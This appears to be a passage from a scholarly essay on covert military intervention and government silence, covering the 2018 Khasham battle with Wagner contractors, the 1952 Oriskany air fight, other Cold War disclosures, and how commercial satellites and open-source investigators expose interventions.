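
Russia had openly bombed the enemies of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, since 2015. It denied using private military contractors, but many fought on the ground for the Wagner Group, a company that the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin financed. People familiar with the deployment told Reuters, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that the Russian military assigned the contractors their missions. Moscow used them because it had to account for the deaths of regular soldiers.

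SBS's *How a four-hour battle between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*, a New York Times article from May 2018, describes other ties to the state. Wagner's men trained at Russian Defence Ministry bases, and its leaders had reportedly received awards in the Kremlin. American officials said the fighters earned a share of output from the oil fields they recaptured for Assad. This commercial motive made it easier to believe that they might attack on their own initiative.

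The Daily Beast's *Did the U.S. Really Kill 200 Russians in Syria* traces the use of Russian contractors in Syria to 2013, when a company called the Slavonic Corps tried to retake oil fields for the government and failed badly. It notes that dead mercenaries attract less attention than young conscripts coming home in zinc-lined coffins.

### The telephone line and the night of 7 February

American and Russian officers in Syria used a "deconfliction" telephone line to warn each other about their operations, so their forces would not collide by accident. They had also agreed on the Euphrates river as a boundary. Assad's forces held the west bank, while the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led militia backed by the United States, held most of the east bank and its gas fields. Der Spiegel's *American Fury: The Truth About the Russian Deaths in Syria* describes a second agreement, which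 let up to 400 pro-Assad fighters stay on the east bank if they remained peaceful.

In early February about 30 American commandos were working with the SDF at an outpost beside a gas plant near Khasham. For a week they watched a hostile force gather nearby. The American air commander, Jeffrey Harrigian, said in CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018) that his side had used the line to Russian officers to remind them who was at the outpost. The officers replied that they did not control the fighters. But according to SBS, American surveillance had picked up the fighters speaking Russian on their radios.

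By the early evening of 7 February, more than 500 men and 27 vehicles had assembled. At about 10.30 p.m. they opened fire on the outpost with tanks, artillery and mortars. For the first fifteen minutes American officers phoned the Russians and urged them to stop the attack. The Americans then fired warning shots, and when the column kept coming they struck it for about three hours with drones, fighter jets, B-52 bombers, gunships, Apache helicopters and rocket artillery. The attackers began to retreat at about 2 a.m. No American was hurt, and one SDF fighter was wounded.

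A source close to Wagner told Reuters that the Americans had warned the Russian military 20 minutes before striking, too late to turn the column around. The source did not know whether anyone had passed the warning on. According to Charter 97's *Media*, a summary of later reporting on the battle, a Kurdish general's Russian contact assured him before the attack that no Russian ground troops were in the area. A Russian counterpart later asked the general for a pause in the bombing to evacuate Russian dead and wounded.

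The US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, told senators in April that the Russian command had "assured us it was not their people", and that he had then directed "for the force, then, to be annihilated". Harrigian had said in February that the commander on the ground made the decision in self-defence. By either account, Russian officers had disowned the men before anyone was killed. That probably made it easier for the Americans to use so much force.

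The source close to Wagner said the attack was meant to test whether the Americans would react, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that it was an attempt to capture a refinery. It is still unclear who approved it. On 22 February the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had intercepted communications suggesting that an unnamed Russian minister had given Prigozhin permission for a "fast and strong" move. If so, the Russian officers on the telephone were either lying or uninformed.

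### What the governments said

The battle was never secret, unlike the air battles over Korea. The American military announced on 8 February that it had struck "pro-regime forces" and killed about 100 of them, but would not say whether any were Russian. Harrigian told reporters on 13 February, "I will not speculate on the composition of this force". When a CNN correspondent asked whether the military had orders to keep quiet to reduce tensions with Russia, Harrigian answered that "nobody told us to, you know, say anything specifically", and that it would take time to establish who had been there.

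Mattis also said he had "no idea why they would attack there" and that Russia had never controlled all the forces in the area. The Moscow Times column *Don't Be Fooled, Russia Attacked U.S. Troops in Syria* (2018) called this a "noble lie" that gave Russian President Vladimir Putin a chance to back down, but it offered no inside evidence about what Mattis was thinking.

Russia's position changed in stages. The Defence Ministry first said that the strikes had wounded 25 Syrian militiamen and that no Russian servicemen were in the area. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the government had no data on other Russians who might be in Syria. On 15 February, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that five people, presumably Russians, might have died. She added that even their citizenship needed checking, according to TRT World's *Russian foreign ministry says five citizens likely killed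 in Syria*. She called reports of tens or hundreds of Russian casualties disinformation.

Five days later the ministry admitted that Russians were among the dead and that several dozen people from Russia and other former Soviet states had been wounded, but it gave no new figure for the dead. RFE/RL's *Russia Says 'Several Dozen' Wounded In Clash With U.S.-Led Forces In Syria* called this Moscow's first formal acknowledgement of heavy casualties among the mercenaries. In a statement published by TASS, the ministry still insisted that they had gone to Syria "of their free will" and that no Russian servicemen or army equipment had taken part. Admitting that Russians had died did not contradict its main claim that none of them were serving soldiers.

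The first official American confirmation came on 12 April, according to TIME's *President Trump's Pick for Secretary of State Just Confirmed 'Hundreds' of Russians*. Mike Pompeo, the CIA director and nominee for secretary of state, told a Senate committee that "a couple hundred Russians were killed". Washington Free Beacon's *Pompeo Confirms U.S. Forces Killed Russian Mercenaries* reports that Senator Jeanne Shaheen had pressed him to punish Russia for interfering in American elections, and that he listed the battle among the administration's tough measures.

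Pressure to look tough on Russia made disclosure attractive in this case, whereas Carson's theory predicts that hawks make it dangerous. In the worked example, this pressure corresponds to a rise in g.

### How the deaths came out

Igor Strelkov, a Russian nationalist who had fought in Ukraine, was the first to report the battle, writing on the social network VKontakte at 5.17 p.m. on 8 February that American aircraft had hit two Wagner units and that nearly 100 men had died. DFRLab's *#PutinAtWar* (2018) describes audio recordings, allegedly of Wagner survivors, that appeared on the same network two days later.

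The Conflict Intelligence Team (CIT), a Russian group that investigates wars from public data, then began to identify the dead by searching social media for posts by friends and relatives. By 13 February it had confirmed one death reported by Reuters and added three more names. In a post quoted by The Moscow Times (2018), the group remarked on how quickly the news had spread, since families often learned of mercenaries' deaths only weeks or months later. CIT had named eight men by 14 February, according to Meduza's *Moscow won't acknowledge the deaths of Russian mercenaries in U.S. airstrikes* (2018).

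Newspapers and news agencies relied more on anonymous sources, and their totals varied widely. Novaya Gazeta said it had confirmed 13 deaths, according to Meduza's *A U.S. airstrike on Assad's supporters in Syria killed an unknown number* (2018). Bloomberg reported about 200, a figure repeated in Common Dreams' *Big Scandal* (2018). *The search for dead Russian mercenaries in Syria* (Barysheva and Ostapchuk, 2018) cites the newspaper Vedomosti's estimate of 50 killed and around 70 injured. A Russian state news site covered Reuters' much higher toll but soon deleted the story, according to The Moscow Times.

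| Date | Who gave the figure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2018 | Russian Defence Ministry | 25 Syrian militiamen wounded | TASS |
| 8 February | US military | About 100 attackers killed, nationality not given | CENTCOM |
| 8 February | Igor Strelkov | Nearly 100 Russians killed | Charter 97 |
| 13 February | Bloomberg | About 200 Russians killed | Common Dreams |
| 13 February | Novaya Gazeta | 13 Russians killed | Meduza |
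| 14 February | CIT | 8 Russians killed, all named | Meduza |
| 15 February | Russian Foreign Ministry | Perhaps 5 Russians killed | TRT World |
| 15 February | Military doctor quoted by Reuters | About 100 killed and 200 injured, mostly Russian contractors | Egypt Independent |
| 19 February | Vedomosti | 50 killed, about 70 injured | Barysheva and Ostapchuk |
| March | Der Spiegel's witnesses | 10–20 Russians and more than 200 attackers killed | Der Spiegel |
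| 12 April | Mike Pompeo | "A couple hundred" Russians killed | TIME |
| May | US documents | 200–300 attackers of all nationalities killed | SBS |
| Autumn 2018 | Ukrainian Security Service | 64 confirmed Wagner deaths | Charter 97 |
| 2023 | Leaked Wagner records | 80 Wagner fighters killed, 186 wounded | Charter 97 |

Some of these figures count only Russians and others count everyone in the attacking force. Pompeo's figure for Russians is close to the American estimate for the whole force, so he may have confused the two.

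The best evidence, in the last row, comes from files leaked from Prigozhin's organisation, which the Dossier Centre, The Insider and other outlets studied. One list, dated 11 May 2018, names 80 men put forward for a posthumous Order of Courage, a Russian state decoration. One Wagner unit, the 5th Assault Squad, had 41 killed and about 140 wounded out of roughly 200 men. The Reuters sources had therefore come very close within eight days of the battle. CIT's list was reliable but covered only a tenth of the dead. Andrei Troshev, a Wagner leader, was badly wrong or lying when he put the deaths at 14 that February.

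The records also undermine Der Spiegel's account. Its reporters spent two weeks interviewing militiamen and other local witnesses, who said that a small group of Russians had been in the wrong place and had not joined the attack. The leaked lists include dead and wounded tank crewmen and casualties from howitzer crews, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Russians were bystanders. Der Spiegel may still be right that many Syrians, Iraqis and Afghans died too.

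### Hiding the dead from Russian voters

Putin's bid for re-election on 18 March gave Moscow another reason to play down the losses. Tsvetkova and Zverev (2019), in *After deadly Syrian battle, evidence of Russian losses was obscured*, found six men whose bodies reached their families more than seven weeks after the battle. Their death certificates gave dates in late February or March. Sergei Gancherov's parents last heard from him on 4 February, and a fellow fighter told his father Gancherov had died in the battle. His death certificate dates his death to 7 March and places it on the other side of Syria.

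Recruiters usually returned a body within two or three weeks, and several relatives said the recruiters had told them not to talk about the deaths. The Russian consulate in Syria issued more than 60 death certificates between the start of 2018 and 8 April, at least 33 of them after the election. Reuters could not establish that they were all for contractors, and Peskov denied that the authorities had delayed any because of the election. A surviving fighter said colleagues had told him the bodies were delayed because reporters were meeting planes at the airport in Rostov. If so, efforts to expose the deaths led Wagner to hide the bodies for longer.

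### Collusion or caution

Carson wrote in February that Russian and American officials had both been quick to say that the dead were private mercenaries. This oversimplifies the American response. The Pentagon was still refusing to identify the dead publicly, though some American officials told reporters anonymously that Russian contractors had taken part.

The Pentagon could have been unsure how many Russians it had killed, because the fight took place at night and the attackers came back for their dead. But it had heard Russians on the radio, so it is hard to believe that it doubted any were there. It kept that evidence private and declined to confirm the allegations, which counts as collusion under Carson's broad definition. No document or firsthand account shows that officials did so to prevent escalation. They may also have wanted to protect their surveillance methods or avoid giving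 a figure they would have to correct.

"Russian denial with American caution" therefore describes the first two weeks best. The caution helped Moscow, and American officials probably knew it. But the two governments did not keep the same secret for long, since Pompeo revealed it within ten weeks, when doing so became useful to him.

### Why no escalation followed

A Niskanen Center piece called it puzzling that neither government showed even a mild reaction to the Russian deaths. One explanation is that the denial worked even though few people believed it. On 21 February the Polish research centre OSW, relying on media comment because there were no polls, reported that some Russian nationalists wanted action against the United States. Putin could ignore them more easily if the dead were volunteers rather than soldiers. Bloch and McManus found a similar excuse in their experiments, although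 they studied Americans deciding how to respond to an attack.

According to OSW, however, more Russians were angry with their own government for hiding the truth and wasting its citizens' lives. This gave Putin a reason to conceal the deaths but not to attack American forces.

The other explanation is that neither side meant to escalate. This has better support, because both governments showed restraint before the public knew anything. The Americans telephoned before they struck and stopped firing when the attackers retreated. Russian officers disowned the column and let the strikes go ahead. Washington also had little public anger to contain because no Americans had died. If the mercenaries had overrun the outpost and killed forty American soldiers, Washington would have found Moscow's denial much harder to accept.

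Pompeo's statement did not lead to a clash either, though by then Putin had won his election and the battle was two months old. Russian forces may have retaliated in a smaller way. In May, American officials said Russia had recently been jamming small drones and gunships of the type used in the battle, but they did not establish that the jamming was a response to it.

Carson saw a moral hazard here too, and wrote in February that Putin probably found it easier to send contractors because he could disavow them. Deniability may also have helped cause the battle. In March a similar force, again including Russian mercenaries, gathered near American troops in the same province. American officers called their Russian counterparts, and this time the force pulled back. Mattis said he believed Russia controlled the force. A call might also have stopped the column on 7 February if Russian officers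 had been willing to take responsibility for it.

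## Escalation control or source protection: telling the motives apart

American officers near Khasham heard Russian on the attackers' radios but would not publicly identify them. They may have wanted to avoid a crisis with Moscow, or to hide how well they could intercept communications. Either motive would have led them to give the same evasive answers at the press briefing. The silences over Korea and Egypt are ambiguous in the same way.

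Source protection means staying silent about what one knows to avoid revealing how one learned it. It is the most serious rival to Carson's explanation, because a government that has detected a covert intervention nearly always has a source to protect. Governments also keep quiet because the truth would embarrass them, because they want to be able to threaten exposure later, or because they don't care enough to speak.

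### What each motive should leave behind

| Motive | In internal papers | In the timing | Once the source is no longer sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation control | Officials discuss retaliation, hawks or a wider war | Silence is strictest while the war could still spread | Silence continues as long as the danger does |
| Source protection | Intelligence agencies object to publication, and officials look for safer evidence to cite | Silence begins as soon as the source produces something | The government speaks if it has anything to gain |
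| Embarrassment | Officials discuss blame, prestige or elections | Silence ends when a success or a new government removes the shame | Silence continues |
| A threat in reserve | Officials prepare the evidence and discuss when to use it | Disclosure comes during a dispute or negotiation | Silence continues until the threat is worth using |
| Indifference | Few papers, and little argument on either side | No clear pattern | The facts come out by accident or on request |

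The worked example shows why the last column matters most. Let k be what the source is worth to the state that has detected the intervention. The state then stays silent if

(1 − q) × Δp × L + k > g

The chance of a leak, q, does not reduce the value of protecting a source, k, because a newspaper can report an intervention without revealing that anyone intercepted a radio message. Suppose one government fears escalation and has no source to protect, so silence is worth 4 units to it. Another does not fear escalation but has a source worth 4 units. If each would gain 2 units by exposing the intervention, both stay silent. If the source then loses its value, only the second government exposes the intervention.

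Silence after a press leak is a poor guide to motive. A government may stay quiet to protect its sources or because it fears escalation, since an unconfirmed report can be much less dangerous than an official statement.

Documents can be much better evidence of motive than silence. Suppose a historian thinks escalation control and source protection are equally likely to explain a particular silence. The silence doesn't favor either explanation, since both motives would lead to it. Suppose also that officials who feared escalation would leave a memo about it 40% of the time, and officials protecting a source would do so 5% of the time. Finding such a memo raises the probability of escalation control from 50% to 89%. Searching a complete archive and finding none lowers it only to 39%, because officials who feared escalation would often leave no such memo. If the archive is closed, the probability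 stays at 50%.

Shulsky's review of Carson notes that a government may hide an enemy's military action because the news would frighten doves at home and increase opposition to the war. A document that mentions "public reaction" could therefore refer to fear of that opposition or to fear of pressure to escalate. Nitze's recollection about Korea is useful because it specifies that the feared reaction was a demand for retaliation.

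### The Oriskany fight

On 18 November 1952, American and Soviet jets fought over the Sea of Japan. The American pilot who did most of the shooting later described an order to keep quiet and the reason for it. Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-075-1*, an official history, recounts that three American carriers had sailed to within about 80 nautical miles of Vladivostok, closer than ever before, to attack the North Korean port of Hoeryong. Seven MiG-15s took off from a Soviet airfield with orders to attack the Navy's aircraft. Unlike the Soviet pilots in Manchuria, who flew under North Korean markings, these pilots belonged to the Soviet Union's own air defences.

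The carrier Oriskany launched four Panther jets, which were about 100 knots slower than the MiGs. Two of the Panthers turned back after one pilot saw a fuel-pump warning. Lieutenant Royce Williams hit a MiG and his wingman followed it down, leaving Williams alone against six. He fired all 760 of his cannon rounds and managed to land on the carrier. The next day the crew found 263 holes in his aircraft, according to *Top Secret*, a 2018 article from DVIDS, the American military's news service.

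The cruiser Helena was secretly carrying a radio interception team from the two-week-old National Security Agency (NSA). The intercepts confirmed that Soviet ground controllers had directed the attack and that the Soviets had lost at least three jets, probably four. Soon after landing, Williams met an admiral and an NSA representative. According to DVIDS, his superiors ordered him not to tell anyone, because publicity would show the Soviets that the Americans could hear their radios.

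This fits source protection very well. The order came at once, the listening agency had someone in the room, and the reason given was the interception. The main weakness is that the account rests on Williams's memory more than sixty years later, not on the text of the order.

The Navy's decision to hide the jets' nationality, but not the fight itself, is harder to explain. Naval intelligence wrote confidential reports on the fight, and in 1953 the squadron's commander described it fairly accurately in *Stag* magazine. But according to Naval History and Heritage Command, these accounts mentioned only "enemy" aircraft or MiGs, and the proof that they were Soviet stayed top secret for decades. If officials had cared only about protecting their listening equipment, they could have told reporters that Navy radar had picked up the approaching jets and that Williams had seen their contrails coming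 from the north, the direction of Vladivostok. That would have hinted at the jets' nationality without revealing any intercepts. So officials may also have wanted to avoid naming the Soviet Union, though none of these accounts records such a motive.

The length of the silence is weak evidence of the motive behind it. Intelligence agencies are slow to release even obsolete secrets, so source protection could explain the silence even though a technique for overhearing fighter pilots in 1952 is unlikely to have stayed valuable until the end of the Cold War. The Soviet government had lost badly, which gave it its own reason to say nothing. Russian sources later revealed that at least four of the seven pilots had died.

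Secrecy deprived Williams of recognition. The officers who drafted his Silver Star citation in 1953 had not seen the intercepts, and the Navy credited him with one MiG shot down and one damaged. In an account published by Korean War Educator, Williams recalled that the pilots' story had elated Eisenhower, who evidently knew more than the public did. By the time the government declassified the details, the five-year limit for awarding the Medal of Honor had long passed, according to *PHOTO*, a press notice from the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. Kelly proposed a waiver in 2022 and secured it in 2025.

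The Navy upgraded Williams's Silver Star to a Navy Cross in January 2023, and President Trump gave him the Medal of Honor on 24 February 2026, during the State of the Union address. Williams was 100, the oldest person ever to receive it, according to the American Legion's *Legionnaire Royce Williams receives Medal of Honor* (2026). The American Legion credits him with shooting down four MiGs, while the U.S. Navy's *Secretary of War inducts Naval Aviator and Medal of Honor recipient* (2026) credits him with shooting down three and severely damaging a fourth.

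### The disclosure dilemma

A government that protects a source may badly want to expose its rival. Carson and the political scientist Allison Carnegie call this the disclosure dilemma. A state has intelligence that another state is breaking international rules, and it wants others to act, but publishing the evidence would reveal how the intelligence was collected. They propose an international organisation that can keep secrets. The state would share its evidence in confidence, and the organisation would check it and act on it without making it public.

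Carnegie and Carson's main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden, the agency began to use more intelligence from its members. At a closed meeting in February 1993, it showed its governing board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. They argue that states shared more intelligence as the agency became better at protecting it.

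In the concluding chapter of *Secrets in Global Governance*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) consider how a capacity for confidentiality affects power and transparency in international organisations. With this solution, however, a state with good satellites can choose which violations the inspectors hear about, and states without access to the evidence have to take it on trust.

Their argument also helps to distinguish the motives. A government that passes its evidence to inspectors wants them to catch the rule-breaker, so its public silence is probably meant to protect sources. A government that colludes in Carson's sense would prefer that nobody act on the evidence. The test is imperfect because sharing evidence in a closed meeting also keeps it from hawks, which could serve escalation control. The test works best when the inspectors' organisation can impose a serious penalty, since a government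 that feared provoking its rival would not want the rival punished.

The Non-Intervention Committee could not have solved the dilemma during the Spanish Civil War, because its chairman passed every complaint to the accused government. If Britain had submitted its decoded Italian naval signals, Italy would soon have changed its codes. The Nyon Agreement let Britain act on what it knew about Italy's submarines without showing anyone the evidence. Britain therefore had good reason not to name Italy, apart from any fear of a wider war.

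### When states exposed their rivals

Governments sometimes publish what they know even when doing so seems dangerous or harmful to them, but the Soviet Union did not tell its people how often American U-2 spy planes flew over the country. Soviet radar had tracked the planes since their first flights there in 1956, and Moscow sent some diplomatic protests. Shulsky's point about weakness applies here, because the Soviets could not shoot the planes down and a loud complaint would have revealed that.

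On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced on 5 May that the plane had been lost but did not mention that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive. Washington claimed that a weather research plane had strayed off course. On 7 May, Khrushchev revealed that he had both the pilot and the wreckage.

The best explanation for Khrushchev's exposure of the flight is that it no longer embarrassed him, since he could now boast of a success. He had no source to protect because he could show the world a prisoner and pieces of the aircraft. He had also withheld the news about Powers just long enough for the Americans to lie. Yet he left Eisenhower a way out by suggesting that the president might not have known about the flight. Eisenhower publicly took responsibility on 11 May, and the following week Khrushchev demanded an apology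 and broke up a summit in Paris. This supports Carson's view that an official admission can do harm that public knowledge of the facts has not done, although the U-2 flights were peacetime espionage, which his theory of covert intervention does not cover.

In 1983 the American government published the kind of evidence it had hidden in 1952. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Moscow at first suggested that the plane had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. But a Japanese listening station had recorded the fighter pilot, and on the day of the attack the American secretary of state, George Shultz, described what the pilot had told his controllers. On 6 September the Americans played the tape to the UN Security Council, and the Soviet government finally admitted that its fighter had stopped the plane.

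Both secrets came from listening to Soviet fighter pilots, so the method of collection alone cannot explain why one stayed hidden for decades and the other came out within hours. The source had probably lost value. In 1952 the equipment was new and American airmen were still fighting the pilots whose radio was being intercepted, but by 1983 Soviet commanders must have assumed that Japan was listening. Washington also had much more to gain from disclosure in 1983. Everybody knew that an airliner had vanished, and proof of Soviet guilt would help Washington in Europe, where it was about to deploy new missiles against strong public opposition.

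Publishing the transcript created a problem for the United States. On 11 September the State Department issued a corrected version in which the pilot also reported firing bursts from his cannon. Moscow had said that its fighter fired warning shots, so the earlier omission made the American account look selective.

Since at least 2005, American officials had accused Iran of letting weapons reach Iraqi militias. On 11 February 2007 officials in Baghdad, speaking anonymously, showed reporters the remains of armour-piercing roadside bombs. They said the Quds Force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had supplied the bombs on orders from the highest levels in Tehran, and that such bombs had killed about 170 American and allied soldiers. The next day General Peter Pace, America's most senior officer, declined to blame Iran's leaders. President George W. Bush then said he was certain the Quds Force had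 supplied the bombs but did not know whether Iran's leaders had ordered it to.

The benefit of speaking publicly explains most of this. In January Bush had announced that he was sending more than 20,000 extra troops to Iraq and would destroy the networks that supplied its militias. The bombs helped to justify both decisions. Showing recovered fragments also revealed little about intelligence sources. Pressure from hawks was weak because the war was unpopular and many critics feared that the government was looking for an excuse to attack Iran.

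In the *Conclusion* to *Secret Wars*, Carson uses Iran's supply of weapons to suggest that the links between limited war, covertness and collusion still matter, though he treats his findings on the case as preliminary. The 2007 briefing is hard to describe as collusion, but Bush left Iran's leaders room to deny responsibility, as Khrushchev had done for Eisenhower in 1960. In 1983, Reagan condemned Moscow but kept arms talks going. Fear of escalation may have affected how far each leader pressed his accusation, even though it did not keep him quiet.

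### How much the cases can prove

The most systematic evidence for Carson's theory is his own test, in which its predictions were correct in 12 of 16 interventions. A case counts only if the government acted as the theory predicts and the records show that it did so for the reasons the theory gives. This standard is stricter than counting the cases in which governments stayed silent. In the H-Diplo roundtable, Schuessler praises Carson for admitting where the evidence is mixed or weak.

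With only 16 interventions, 12 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 48% to 93%, even if the interventions were a random sample. They are not a random sample, nor are they independent, since they come from four wars in which the same governments appear repeatedly. Carson devised the theory and also judged the cases, and another historian might read some of the same papers differently.

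Schuessler does not identify the four misses, and they could mean different things. A government that hid its intervention to surprise the enemy would have acted as the theory predicts, but for a different reason from the one the theory gives. A government that publicised its rival's intervention when it had good reason to fear a wider war would have contradicted the theory. If most of the misses concern whether to expose a rival, the total of 12 makes the evidence for tacit collusion look stronger than it is.

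Carson compares his theory with two older explanations of secrecy, that states want an advantage over the enemy and that leaders want to get around doves. According to Schuessler, Carson argues that neither easily explains why a state would keep its rival's secret. But source protection is a form of the first explanation, since hiding interception equipment preserves an advantage, and it easily explains the order to Williams. Carson compares secrecy to a Swiss army knife because leaders use it for so many problems, and he regards the explanations as compatible. A case can therefore count as a success for his theory even if the same officials were also protecting a source.

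The archives are also uneven. To support his warning about authoritarian secrecy, Reiter cites research that found authoritarian governments' ability to conceal terrorist attacks may distort comparisons with democracies. Russia has released papers on Korea but has published no official account of the Soviet role in Vietnam. China's foreign ministry opened part of its archive in 2004 and closed most of it within a decade. Historians therefore know far more about why Washington stayed silent than about why Moscow or Beijing did, even though tacit collusion requires a motive on each side.

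Declassification probably biases the evidence towards Carson's theory too. A government can release papers about its fear of escalation once the war is over, but it may keep papers about intelligence sources closed for much longer. Suppose officials kept 100 secrets, half to prevent escalation and half to protect sources, and historians learn of 80% of the first half and 30% of the second. They will know of 40 escalation cases and 15 source cases, so escalation control will seem to explain about 73% of the known secrets, though it explains only 50% of all 100. Nobody knows the actual rates, and some secrets of both kinds will never come out.

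Larger datasets do not easily solve these problems, because researchers compiled many of them from public accounts of who fought. In his reply to Reiter, Carson argued that two of the most widely used, Correlates of War and Militarized Interstate Disputes, are wrong about who took part in some conflicts, when, and with what consequences. Reiter and his colleagues have begun to correct such data, for instance by recording the substantial aid the Soviet Union secretly gave China against Japan in the 1930s.

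The Correlates of War dataset counts a state as a war participant if it sends at least 1,000 troops into combat or loses 100 people in battle. The Soviet Union passed both thresholds in Korea, but the dataset does not list it as one. A researcher studying escalation who used the dataset to measure how often nuclear powers fight each other would miss nearly three years of air combat between the United States and the Soviet Union.

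## When satellites and outside investigators can see

Governments held nearly all the proof of the air war over Korea, so historians waited decades for it. Today a private company could photograph the MiGs on their Manchurian airfields every day and sell the pictures to a newspaper. Such pictures make it harder to hide an intervention from the public, but they don't oblige any government to admit to one. Winter-Levy thought Carson's book treated this change too briefly. Carson expects states to adapt by relying more on open secrets.

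### What outsiders can find out

The US government first let private companies run imaging satellites in 1992. According to Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*, the arms-control researcher Igor Morić calculates that all commercial satellites together could now photograph every place on Earth every few hours. That article and *Blind Spots* (2026), in the journalism magazine CJR, describe what the main providers offer.

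| Provider | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Planet Labs | About 200 satellites that photograph most of the world's land once a day |
| Vantor, formerly Maxar | Ten satellites that can pick out an object the size of a cutting board, return to a priority site 15 times a day and deliver a picture in as little as 15 minutes |
| Airbus | Sharp pictures for the low hundreds of dollars each |
| Copernicus, the EU's programme | Free but less detailed images, including radar images |
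| HawkEye 360 | Thirty satellites that locate radio and radar signals and pass over most places about once an hour |

Large ships and most aircraft also broadcast their identity and position, which anyone can follow on public websites. A crew can switch off the transmitter or send a false position, but if a ship uses its radar, HawkEye's satellites can still trace the signal.

Soldiers and bystanders also post pictures from their phones, and in Russia, officials and criminals leak or sell passport and travel records. Bellingcat, an investigative group founded in 2014, used such records to identify the Russian officers who poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Winter-Levy cites newspaper reports that British officials learned of several of Bellingcat's findings only shortly before the public did. Britain had already accused Russia, but a government that wanted to keep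 such findings secret would have had almost no time to arrange it.

### Tracing a weapon to a state

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. All 298 people aboard died. Bellingcat's researchers began with photos and videos that local people had posted of a Buk missile launcher on the road that day. They compared the buildings and trees in each picture with satellite images to work out where the launcher had been, and used shadows to estimate the time.

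They then found the same vehicle in videos of a military convoy that had left Kursk, in Russia, in late June. Buk launchers look much alike, so they matched it by details such as dents in the side skirt and the remains of a painted number. They used the social media accounts of soldiers in the convoy to link it to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. An official investigation led by the Netherlands reached the same conclusion in 2018, which Russia rejected. Tracing the launcher this way established where it came from, but not who ordered the crew to fire.

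Sometimes investigators can identify the culprit by elimination. On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, a missile killed about 175 people, most of them children, at a girls' school in Minab. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that journalists used satellite images to show that a precision weapon had hit the school. Bellingcat compared a video of the attack with footage of an American Tomahawk missile over Tehran. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks, so the United States was probably responsible.

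President Trump denied it, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that open-source research was "not the place to determine what did or did not happen". By early April, news organisations had reported that the American military's own investigation blamed the United States. In May, according to CJR, Hegseth was still telling Congress that the matter was under investigation. The strike was part of an open war rather than a covert intervention, but it shows how long a government can refuse to acknowledge facts after outsiders have established them.

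### What visibility changes for a rival

Suppose investigators are certain to expose the intervention, so q in the worked example is 1. If an unconfirmed report brings a share s of the danger, the rival's silence prevents (1 − s) × 4 units of harm, while speaking would bring it a gain of 2. The rival should still keep quiet if s is below 0.5, meaning that official confirmation accounts for more than half the danger. Collusion can therefore be worthwhile even when satellites reveal an intervention, provided that people react much more strongly to a government's statement than to a newspaper's.

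*Private Eyes in the Sky* (Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos, 2021) used survey experiments to show that commercial satellite images shift public opinion and can strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from the government. In an article about commercial images of China's missile programme, Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg warned that such images may push leaders towards confrontation if they mobilise the public. Carson describes the same pressure from hawks, but a private company could set it off without any official statement.

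Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that a covert operation is more likely to be exposed in a country with dense communications networks. Using declassified American military and electoral interventions that aimed to subvert foreign governments during the Cold War, they found that leaders were less likely to choose covert action over the alternatives where the risk of exposure was high. The result held for five measures of communications networks and survived placebo tests, which look for an effect where the theory predicts none. Joseph and Poznansky conclude that covert operations of the Cold War kind may no longer occur.

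That claim seems too strong. The data cover one country and only the operations it has declassified. Countries with many telephones and newspapers also tend to be richer and harder to subvert, and statistical controls may not fully account for those differences. Russia sent troops into Ukraine in 2014 even though many people there carried smartphones. Leaders who expect exposure may give up an operation, or they may go ahead and deny it.

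### Russian forces in Ukraine from 2014

Soldiers without insignia seized Crimea at the end of February 2014. Putin first called them local self-defence forces, then acknowledged in April, after annexing the peninsula, that Russian servicemen had been there. Russia denied for much longer that its troops were in eastern Ukraine. De Buchet (2025) writes in *Crisis of Secrecy* that smartphone photos shared on social media gave "incontrovertible proof" of their presence. When Ukraine captured ten Russian paratroopers in August 2014, Moscow said they had crossed the border by accident, much as Washington had planned to blame navigational error for deaths in Laos.

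Ukraine and NATO also publicised the Russian presence rather than colluding to hide it, and NATO released commercial satellite images to support its case. The United States and the European Union imposed heavier sanctions after the destruction of the airliner, though it is hard to separate their reaction to the evidence from their reaction to the 298 deaths.

Exposure did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Russia sent regular troops into major battles there in August 2014 and again in early 2015, but it tried harder to hide them. In May 2015 Putin made the deaths of soldiers in peacetime "special operations" a state secret, and a 2019 law banned soldiers from using smartphones on duty.

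Russia's denial remained useful even though few Western officials believed it. The ceasefire agreement signed in Minsk in February 2015 called for the withdrawal of foreign armed formations but did not say whose they were, just as the Nyon Agreement had not named Italy. Russia could present itself as a mediator, and Germany and France could negotiate with Putin without first settling whether Russia was at war.

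The fighting stayed mostly in eastern Ukraine until Russia invaded openly in February 2022. The pretence that Russia was not fighting there may have helped to contain the war, but no Western government had wanted to fight a nuclear power over the region. Years of detailed exposure did not create demand for such a war either. If pressure from hawks were the main danger, exposure should have produced more of it.

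### North Korean soldiers in Kursk

On 18 October 2024 South Korea's National Intelligence Service announced that Russian navy ships had carried 1,500 North Korean special forces soldiers to Vladivostok, as Barton and Shin (2024) reported for AFP. The agency said North Korea planned to send about 12,000 troops in all. It also said the soldiers had received Russian uniforms, weapons and forged identity papers, according to ABC News' *South Korean intelligence says North has sent troops to aid Russia's war*.

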